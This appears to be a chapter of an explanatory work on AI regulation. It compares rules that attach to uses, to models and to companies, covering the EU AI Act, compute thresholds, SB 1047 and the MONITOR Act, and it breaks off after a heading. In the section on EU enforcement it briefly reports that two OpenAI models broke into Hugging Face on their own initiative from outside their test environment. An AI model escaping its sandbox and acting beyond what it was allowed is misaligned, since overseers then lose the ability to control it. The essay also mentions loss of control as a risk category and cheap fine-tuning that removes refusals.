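Eleven months later, the UK government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It still thought that focusing on use in a specific context was more effective for "the large majority of AI systems". But it made an exception for highly capable general-purpose systems, because one flaw in such a system could cause harm in many sectors at once. Existing law mostly applies to organisations that deploy or use an application, and they may be badly placed to find the flaw.

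Ministers illustrated this with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies, which buys a recruitment tool from a company called Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool runs on a foreign company's foundation model and was trained on biased historic employment data. It rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, even though it had probably done nothing wrong beyond buying a bad product. The law might sometimes apply to the tool's maker, but it would be hard to apply to the company that trained the model.

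Ministers therefore examined binding duties for the few companies that develop the most capable systems, with thresholds that combined training compute and capability tests. They lost the July 2024 election before legislating, and in 2026 a later government moved towards taking powers over AI companies.

Despite the exception, the argument about clothing shops and hospitals works well for products with a single use. But the government that had argued most clearly for regulating uses concluded within a year that this approach didn't work for models with thousands of uses.

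### Germany's pyramid of risk levels

The UK government left regulators to judge each use as it came up. The alternative is to sort uses into levels in advance. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the federal government had appointed, proposed this in its *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019). It ranked algorithmic systems by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and drew the result as a pyramid with five levels:

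- Level 1, negligible potential for harm: no special rules. The software in a drinks machine belongs here.
- Level 2, some potential for harm: duties such as publishing a risk assessment, with checks by the authorities afterwards.
- Level 3, regular or significant potential for harm: possibly approval before anyone uses the system.
- Level 4, serious potential for harm: possibly a live connection that lets the authorities monitor the system continuously.
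- Level 5, untenable potential for harm: a partial or complete ban.

The European Commission cited this proposal in its February 2020 white paper on AI, and the EU's AI Act has a similar structure with four levels. The German proposal is stricter at the upper levels. Emergency triage would plausibly be at Level 3 or 4. At Level 3, the software firm might need an authority's approval before selling to hospitals, whereas under the AI Act it will mostly assess its own product. At Level 4, the authority could monitor the product's rankings through a live connection. If that connection included the nurses' corrections, the authority could also see that the nurses made none on some nights.

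### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The use-based part of the AI Act consists mainly of a list of bans and a list of high-risk uses. The banned practices include social scoring, harmful manipulation and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They apply to companies that sell such systems and organisations that use them, and the maximum fine for a violation is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

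Some of these bans apply only in certain settings. A call centre may not use software that infers its employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use the same software on its customers, although that counts as a high-risk use. Other bans, such as the one on indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases, are closer to rules on development.

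The European Union's newest AI ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and will foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material.

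The legislature added that the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, which is what a supporter of use-based rules would want. But the safeguards it suggests include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, so even a ban on a particular use can affect how a company trains its model.

A system can count as high-risk by either of two routes, which CMS's *High-risk AI systems* describes. One is for AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The other is for uses that the legislature lists in Annex III of the Act, under eight headings:

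- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Emergency patient triage falls under essential services. The triage product may also be a medical device, in which case the other route could apply too.

The annex lists specific purposes within each area, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it classes software that marks exams as high-risk, but not software that books classrooms. For critical infrastructure, it covers only safety components, so the UK government's scratch detector would probably be exempt in the EU too. The main difference between the two approaches is that the EU legislature decided in advance for every member state, while the UK government left the decision to each regulator.

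A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task. The software firm might argue that its list only prepares for a nurse's decision. This argument would almost certainly fail, because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automatically evaluating a person's health.

Whether the high-risk rules apply usually depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, which can differ from what people do with it. The Digital Omnibus explicitly treats AI as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it only for convenience, efficiency or assistance to users. A company therefore has some influence over which rules apply to it, but an authority can read its advertisements as well as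 its instructions. A manual saying that the product is only for administrative use wouldn't help if the company's brochure promised faster triage. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

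The legislature's main reasons were the "delayed preparation of standards" and member states' delays in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess companies. This weakens the argument that rules about outcomes outlast changes in technique. The requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy" may well outlast several generations of AI, but companies couldn't work out how to comply until somebody wrote technical standards for the current one. Those standards will need revising as the technology changes, even if the statute doesn't change.

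Rules for general-purpose AI models, which don't depend on use, have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Enforcement began a year later. So in December 2026, the laboratory in the hospital case has enforceable duties under the Act, while the high-risk duties of the software firm and the hospital are still a year away. The hospital must already support its staff's AI literacy, but the Digital Omnibus weakened that duty too. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and now they have to take measures to support it.

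Some products may never come under the high-risk rules. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the firm sold its product to a private hospital in early 2027 and didn't change the design, the woman who waited four hours might still not benefit from the high-risk rules in 2029.

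### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Once the high-risk rules apply to a use, the provider must do most of the work. Article 16 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, requires quality management, a conformity assessment before sale, the CE marking that shows a product meets EU rules, and registration. The provider must also ensure that the system meets the technical requirements listed in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, beginning with risk management and data governance. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The table applies both sets of duties to the triage product.

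| Matter | Software firm, as provider | Hospital, as deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Assess conformity, add the CE marking, register the product | If it is a public body, check that the product is registered and register its own use |
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle | Follow the instructions and monitor how the product works |
| Data | Train and test on relevant, representative data | Make sure the data it enters are relevant and representative, where it controls them |
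| Oversight | Design the product so that people can oversee it | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Serious incidents | Investigate, correct and report to the authorities | Tell the firm immediately, then the authorities |
| Patients | No direct duty to inform them | Tell them that it uses the product |

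Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most listed systems, as EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes.

This division makes sense because the firm has the training data and the technical documentation, which a hospital would struggle to get. But it means that regulating uses also regulates development, since the triage firm must document how it developed its product and show that its data were suitable. Companies that call for rules on use instead of development generally have much lighter requirements in mind.

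### Guidance in the United States and India

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued guidance on two kinds of use. In its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), OMB told agencies how to regulate AI in the private sector. It set out ten principles, including public participation, fairness and interagency coordination, and warned agencies against holding AI to an impossibly high standard. Agencies were to compare an AI application with whatever it would replace, which for the triage product means tired nurses rather than a perfect ranking.

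The OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. The OMB presumes that assessing patients' risks is high-impact. If a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs bought the triage product, the department would have to test it first, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train the nurses, arrange human oversight and give patients a way to appeal. If it couldn't, it would have to stop using the product unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

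The memorandum's trigger is much the same as the AI Act's, but the memorandum gives nearly all the duties to the deployer and doesn't bind the software firm directly. A federal department is such a large customer that it can put its requirements into a contract and expect companies to accept them. A small rural hospital with the same duties would find this much harder.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. One of their seven principles favours innovation over restraint, and they recommend against a separate AI law for now. The drafting committee thought that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection could handle many of the risks, with sectoral regulators taking the lead in their own fields. The committee proposed grading liability by what each party did, how risky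 that was and whether the party had taken due care.

The committee also found gaps. India's main information technology statute dates from 2000 and gives special treatment to "intermediaries", companies that pass on or store other people's content. It is unclear whether that term covers a company whose model writes the content, and the committee recommended clarifying it. A law that regulates conduct can outlast several technologies, but it still has to define whose conduct it covers, and those categories also become outdated.

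### The argument over California's SB 1047

The best-known American dispute about regulating uses was over California's 2024 bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest AI models, defined by training compute and cost, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm.

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard (2024) told the bill's sponsors that a model is general-purpose software, like a word processor or a calculator, and that its creator can't prevent every harmful use. If creators were liable anyway, he argued, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools, and open-source development would suffer. He urged legislators to regulate the riskiest applications instead, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

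Nobody could give the guarantee that Howard describes, but a law can require less, such as testing a model and disclosing its known weaknesses. The comparison with a word processor fits misuse better than error. If someone types a ransom note, the word processor hasn't malfunctioned. In the hospital case, the model malfunctioned in the sense that it misread a description, and the patient was harmed although nobody was trying to misuse the model.

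In June 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) recommended that legislators regulate AI systems rather than models. Howard later added that the bill's original definition of AI had been meant for systems, and that a drafting error had caused the problem he objected to. Regulating systems differs from regulating uses. A rule for every chatbot would cover systems and not models, but it would treat the clothing shop's chatbot the same as the hospital's.

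Matt Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, put the case more broadly. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so his employer would gain from lighter rules on development. His main points are these:

- The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but doesn't create a special regime for making hammers.
- American law left the internet's basic protocols alone and regulated the websites and applications that people built on them.
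- Laws against fraud, unfair trade practices and discrimination have no exception for AI, so governments should enforce them and train prosecutors to do so.
- Startups can't afford the lawyers they would need to comply with complicated rules on development, so such rules would help the largest companies.

The last two points are strong. A new AI law does little for fraud victims if prosecutors can't build cases under existing law, and fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. The history is selective, though. Governments regulate how companies design and make cars, aircraft and medicines, largely because buyers can't check these products themselves. A patient likewise can't see that a model is bad with unusual symptoms. Perault's examples also tend to involve a wrongdoer, and it isn't obvious whom a prosecutor would charge in the hospital case.

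California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and applied stringent standards to even a basic function "so long as a large system deploys it". He also wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

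Opponents of model-based rules often cite this message, but only part of it supports their view. The objection about high-risk environments supports regulating uses. A legislature could meet the objection about smaller models, which is about measuring danger by size, by testing what models can do, whatever their use. Newsom also rejected waiting for a catastrophe and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but also applies to developers of the largest models.

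In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, and some are good examples of use-based rules. AB 3030 makes hospitals and clinics tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The rule is short, and a clinic can easily tell whether it applies. But it covers only messages to patients, not a ranked list on a nurse's screen, so it wouldn't help the woman in the emergency department.

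### The hospital case

Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, once they apply, the software firm would have the heaviest obligations. It would have to test its product for triage and train it on data that suit the hospitals it sells to. Article 10 requires data that reflect the geographical setting where the provider intends the system to be used. If the firm marketed its product to rural hospitals, records from a few city hospitals would probably not be enough.

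Under Article 26, the hospital would have to tell patients that it uses the product, and the people overseeing it would need the right skills and authority as well as "the necessary support". Support matters most on the busy nights, because the nurses may have had the competence, training and authority to overrule the list, but the managers hadn't given them the time. The same article leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, so its lawyers would argue that the regulator has no say over staffing. That argument should fail if the instructions required a check on every patient, because a deployer may choose how to carry out the oversight that the provider specified, but not whether to carry it out.

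If the delay seriously damaged the woman's health, the hospital would also have to report it to the firm at once, and then to the authorities. Its staff could do so only if they realised that the ranking had contributed to the delay.

Under the UK government's approach, the medicines regulator could examine the product if it is a medical device, the Care Quality Commission could ask why nobody checked the list, and the Information Commissioner could look at how the firm used patients' records. Each knows its own subject well, and together they could probably deal with most of what the firm and the hospital did wrong.

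On a purely use-based view, the laboratory would owe the woman nothing, because it trained a model that can write, translate and answer questions and didn't offer it for triage. Supporters consider this the right result, because the firm chose to use the model in an emergency department and should have checked that it was good enough. This is reasonable for a single product. But if ten firms had built medical products on the same model, each would have to discover the model's weakness with rare descriptions separately, and could only work around it. A health regulator that found the weakness in one product could warn the other nine firms, but could not order the laboratory to fix the model.

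## The view that obligations should attach to models

Supporters of model-based regulation would give the laboratory in the hospital case its own duties, arising from a property of the model rather than from how anyone later uses it.

### The case for starting with the model

A general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to examine. One model can sort patients, mark essays and draft contracts, and the laboratory that developed it doesn't know most of the companies that will build products with it. A legislature that waits for each use to appear has to deal with the same model again in every sector.

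The model's flaws also pass to the products built on it. Suppose it takes €100,000 worth of doctors' time to discover that the model misreads rare descriptions of symptoms. Ten medical software firms would spend €1 million to discover this separately, and any firm that skipped the testing would miss the flaw. The laboratory could pay for the testing once and tell all ten. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "monoculture" for a market in which one or a few models dominate, so that their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. A monoculture also weakens second opinions. If the rural hospital had sent the woman's notes to another hospital with a different triage product built on the same model, it might well have got the same wrong answer.

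Finally, the developer is usually the only company that can correct the model itself, because it has the training data and the weights (the trained numbers inside the model). The software firm can add a filter or fine-tune the model on better records, but it is working around a fault whose cause it can't see. This argument is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because a firm with its own copy can retrain it freely and the developer can't recall the copies.

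Attaching obligations to models also makes supervision easier. Goemans and colleagues point out that training the most capable models is so expensive that only a few companies do it. A regulator would therefore have few companies to supervise, whereas health regulators alone have thousands of hospitals.

### What the EU requires for every general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, Chapter V. The Act describes such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, which a company can't easily check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. (FLOP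 are the arithmetic operations used in training, and 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.)

The compute threshold is a rule of thumb, and a model's actual range of abilities overrides it. A model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model counts even if it falls below the threshold.

The provider of any general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53:

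- Write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. The Commission reads "free" strictly, so a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or charges companies with more than a certain number of users.

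Article 53 mostly requires documentation. It sets no minimum standard for model quality, so a provider can comply by accurately documenting a poor model.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 line

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model as one of these risks.

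This definition would be very hard to apply on its own, so the legislature added a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

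A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Act compares a model with "the most advanced models", so the standard rises as the technology improves, and a model that crossed the threshold in 2025 might be able to leave the category later. The Commission won't accept the argument that good safeguards have made a dangerous model safe, because the duties exist to make providers maintain those safeguards. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

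Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The European Commission expects this work to continue throughout the model's life cycle, which in its view begins with the main training run. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research and development before release, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

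These rules require a provider to notify the Commission and manage the risks, but not to get a licence before releasing the model.

### Working out the compute

For many language models, a good approximation of the compute used in training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

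Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). With 100 billion parameters (10^11), it uses

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just below the line. With 120 billion parameters, it uses

6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just above it. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use, but only the second comes with the duties on evaluation, incidents and security.

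The calculation is also inexact. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent. For the smaller model, that gives a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so an honest provider could report a figure below the threshold when the true figure is above it.

Providers can instead calculate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days.

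Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which compute the company has to count. The total includes fine-tuning before release, so the 100-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if later training added 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the company discarded. It excludes failed experiments and safety testing, which is sensible, since counting tests could lead a company to test less to stay below the threshold.

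The most questionable omission concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then distil it into one with 20 billion parameters. The company would count the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private training data, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the large one. The small model could do much of what the large one does and stay below the threshold.

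The short formula also assumes that a model uses all its parameters on every token, but many large models use only some of them. A trillion-parameter model that used 32 billion per token would need only about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy". It used compute for its 10^23 rule of thumb because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and providers can estimate it fairly easily.

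### The code of practice

Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk but does not specify how. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

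A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that sets out the levels of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, tests for them, normally with outside evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also considers others, such as risks to public health.

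Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it explains are mandatory. A signatory can show compliance by following the code, and the Commission may reduce a fine because of it. Anyone else must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and can expect more questions. Following the code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

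OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

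The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. That is a small team for testing models, even with few companies to supervise, because each company has far more people working on its models.

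An incident in July showed how much the Commission depends on being told about incidents. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative, from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, though it isn't clear that it covered this one, and the Commission couldn't yet have fined anyone for failing to report.

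Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model's life cycle, so a company could plausibly argue that the 2027 deadline also applies to a much improved version of an old model.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Most companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. In the European Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances. A spokesperson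 quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that a small modification shouldn't bring all the duties with it.

The triage firm is nowhere near the line. Suppose the laboratory's model is the one with 120 billion parameters, so that a third of its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm fine-tunes it on 200,000 triage records of about 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens:

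6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about one 17,000th of the amount needed. The firm will be the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that entails, but not the provider of a model.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the laboratory used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company above the line for an ordinary model only has to document its changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company takes on all the duties, including notification.

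The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a modification can have a large effect while using little compute. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model's performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Very little compute is also needed to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That surely changes the model's systemic risk, so it meets the Commission's underlying test, but it falls far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could depart from the threshold, which is only indicative, but a company that had relied on the published guidance would have good grounds to object.

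The triage firm faces two further complications. First, it bought access to the model and may have fine-tuned it on the laboratory's computers without ever holding the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model, so the laboratory might count as having made the change. Second, if a laboratory outside the EU had clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and the firm sold a product built on that model in the EU anyway, the firm would become the model's provider and would have to document a training process it had no part in.

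### Thresholds in the United States and South Korea

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold than the EU later did. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might help somebody design a pathogen. A model-based rule can therefore account for the kind of danger as well as for size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

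California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That compute threshold is a little under a third of 10^26, close to the one the Commission later chose for modifiers, though the Commission's is a share of the original model's compute rather than a fixed amount.

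South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system for managing incidents, and report to the science ministry. A government decree limits these duties to AI that meets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, uses the most advanced technology, and can affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. In the EU, exceeding the EU's compute threshold alone creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut. The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

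If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens and uses all its parameters for every token, it reaches the EU's training-compute threshold at about 111 billion parameters and South Korea's at about 1.1 trillion.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, protect the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
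| US executive order | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown, reasonable care, audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two conditions | Manage risks and report to the ministry | In force, with fines suspended |
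| MONITOR Act | An advanced model | Get approval before release | Introduced in December 2026 |

### Approval before release

The last row is the most demanding. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his press release (carried by Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Independent organisations, not the government, would do the testing. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed making release conditional on a federal evaluation programme for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier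 AI*.

The argument for approval is the same as for medicines. Most buyers can't test the product, and some mistakes can't be undone. Mistakes are especially hard to undo with open weights, since an order to withdraw a model doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Under the EU's approach, the provider assesses its own model first, and the EU relies on 36 people to catch bad assessments.

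This approach would cause delay and give the regulator a great deal of power. A medicine has one or two intended uses, so a regulator can ask whether it works for them. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to decide which dangers to test for and how much of each to allow, and even harmless uses would have to wait for that decision.

The United States may already have something like this system without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the administration's approach "de facto licensing" and objects that it operates in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Hashim and colleagues also see the MONITOR Act as putting current practice into law. A developer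 would probably be better off with a published procedure and a right of appeal than with an unpublished procedure, even if the standard were just as strict.

### Where the model ends

Every rule in the table needs a definition of what it applies to. The EU's is incomplete because the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" with certain features but never defines an AI model. Sun and colleagues found that this is common, and that many definitions describe a model only as part of a system. They attribute this to policymakers' focus on systems for many years.

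Existing definitions of a model fall into two main groups. Some treat it as something built from parameters and an architecture. Others treat it as a representation of something, such as the world or the training data. The first group clearly excludes the triage product's database of clinical protocols. Under the second, a lawyer could argue that the database is part of the model because it is part of how the product represents medicine. Sun and colleagues prefer the first, partly because it isn't obvious what a modern language model is a model of.

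Even a perfect definition leaves a harder problem, because a product can have abilities that the model lacks when tested alone. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Connecting a debugger doesn't change the model's weights or add to its training compute. Giving a model more computing time when it answers similarly improves what it can do. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

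Good developers test their models with tools attached, but they can't try every combination that customers will invent. Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments should keep rules on models and add others, including rules on systems, organisations and cloud services. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with its customers. Their point about tools still seems right, since a rule based only on testing the model without tools would have missed what Big Sleep could do.

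Legislators have begun to address this problem in bills. The July version of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) excludes harm caused by a model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute". This avoids drawing the boundary in advance, but leaves it to be argued after each accident, when engineers for both companies will have reasons to disagree about what contributed.

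The line between model and system also doesn't separate one company's work from another's. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the triage firm's fine-tuning is part of the model, so an investigator might correctly find that "the model" misread the woman's notes when the fault came entirely from the firm's city records. The investigator could check by giving the notes to the laboratory's original model, without the firm's training. If that model also missed the urgency, the weakness was there before the fine-tuning, and if it didn't, the firm probably introduced the fault.

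### The laboratory in the hospital case

The laboratory sells access to a general-purpose model, so it has the Article 53 duties if the model is above the lower size threshold. Its documentation should have given the firm a good understanding of the model's limits. But the laboratory's only medical test of the model was a few exam questions, and Article 53 doesn't require more. It could honestly have written that it had hardly tested the model on medical work. That would have helped the firm, though it wouldn't have revealed the weakness with rare descriptions.

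If the model had 100 billion parameters, the laboratory's duties would probably end there. With 120 billion, the laboratory would also have to look for systemic risks. I don't think the weakness would count as one, though one could argue that it does because it affects public health and spreads to every product built on the model. The wording requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and misreading an unusual symptom is a lack of capability that smaller models share, usually to a worse degree. The four compulsory risks in the code of practice also concern what a model can do, not what it gets wrong. So the EU's chapter on models gives little support to the best argument for regulating them, which is that a developer can fix a flaw once for everybody.

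The duty to report incidents would help more. The European Commission counts as an incident any malfunction of a model with systemic risk that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health. If the wait seriously damaged the woman's heart and the laboratory learned why, it would have to tell the AI Office, and signatories to the code have 15 days to do so. Ten such reports from different products would reveal a pattern that no single hospital could see. But the laboratory has to hear about the harm first, and the hospital's own duty to report serious incidents doesn't begin until December 2027.

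Because the firm builds on the model, it can complain to the AI Office that the laboratory's documentation was inadequate, without waiting for a report. The office can then demand the test results or evaluate the model itself. If the laboratory corrected the model, the firm would have to test its triage product again before switching to the new version, because a change that improves how the model handles rare symptoms could easily make it worse at handling some common ones.

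## The view that obligations should attach to the companies that build AI

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should base regulation on the company that develops a model rather than on the model itself, and should regulate large AI companies much as they regulate banks and insurers. The duties would depend on the size of a company's AI research and could cover all of the company's risky activities. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published the paper in July 2025. Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office.

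### Why banks rather than medicines

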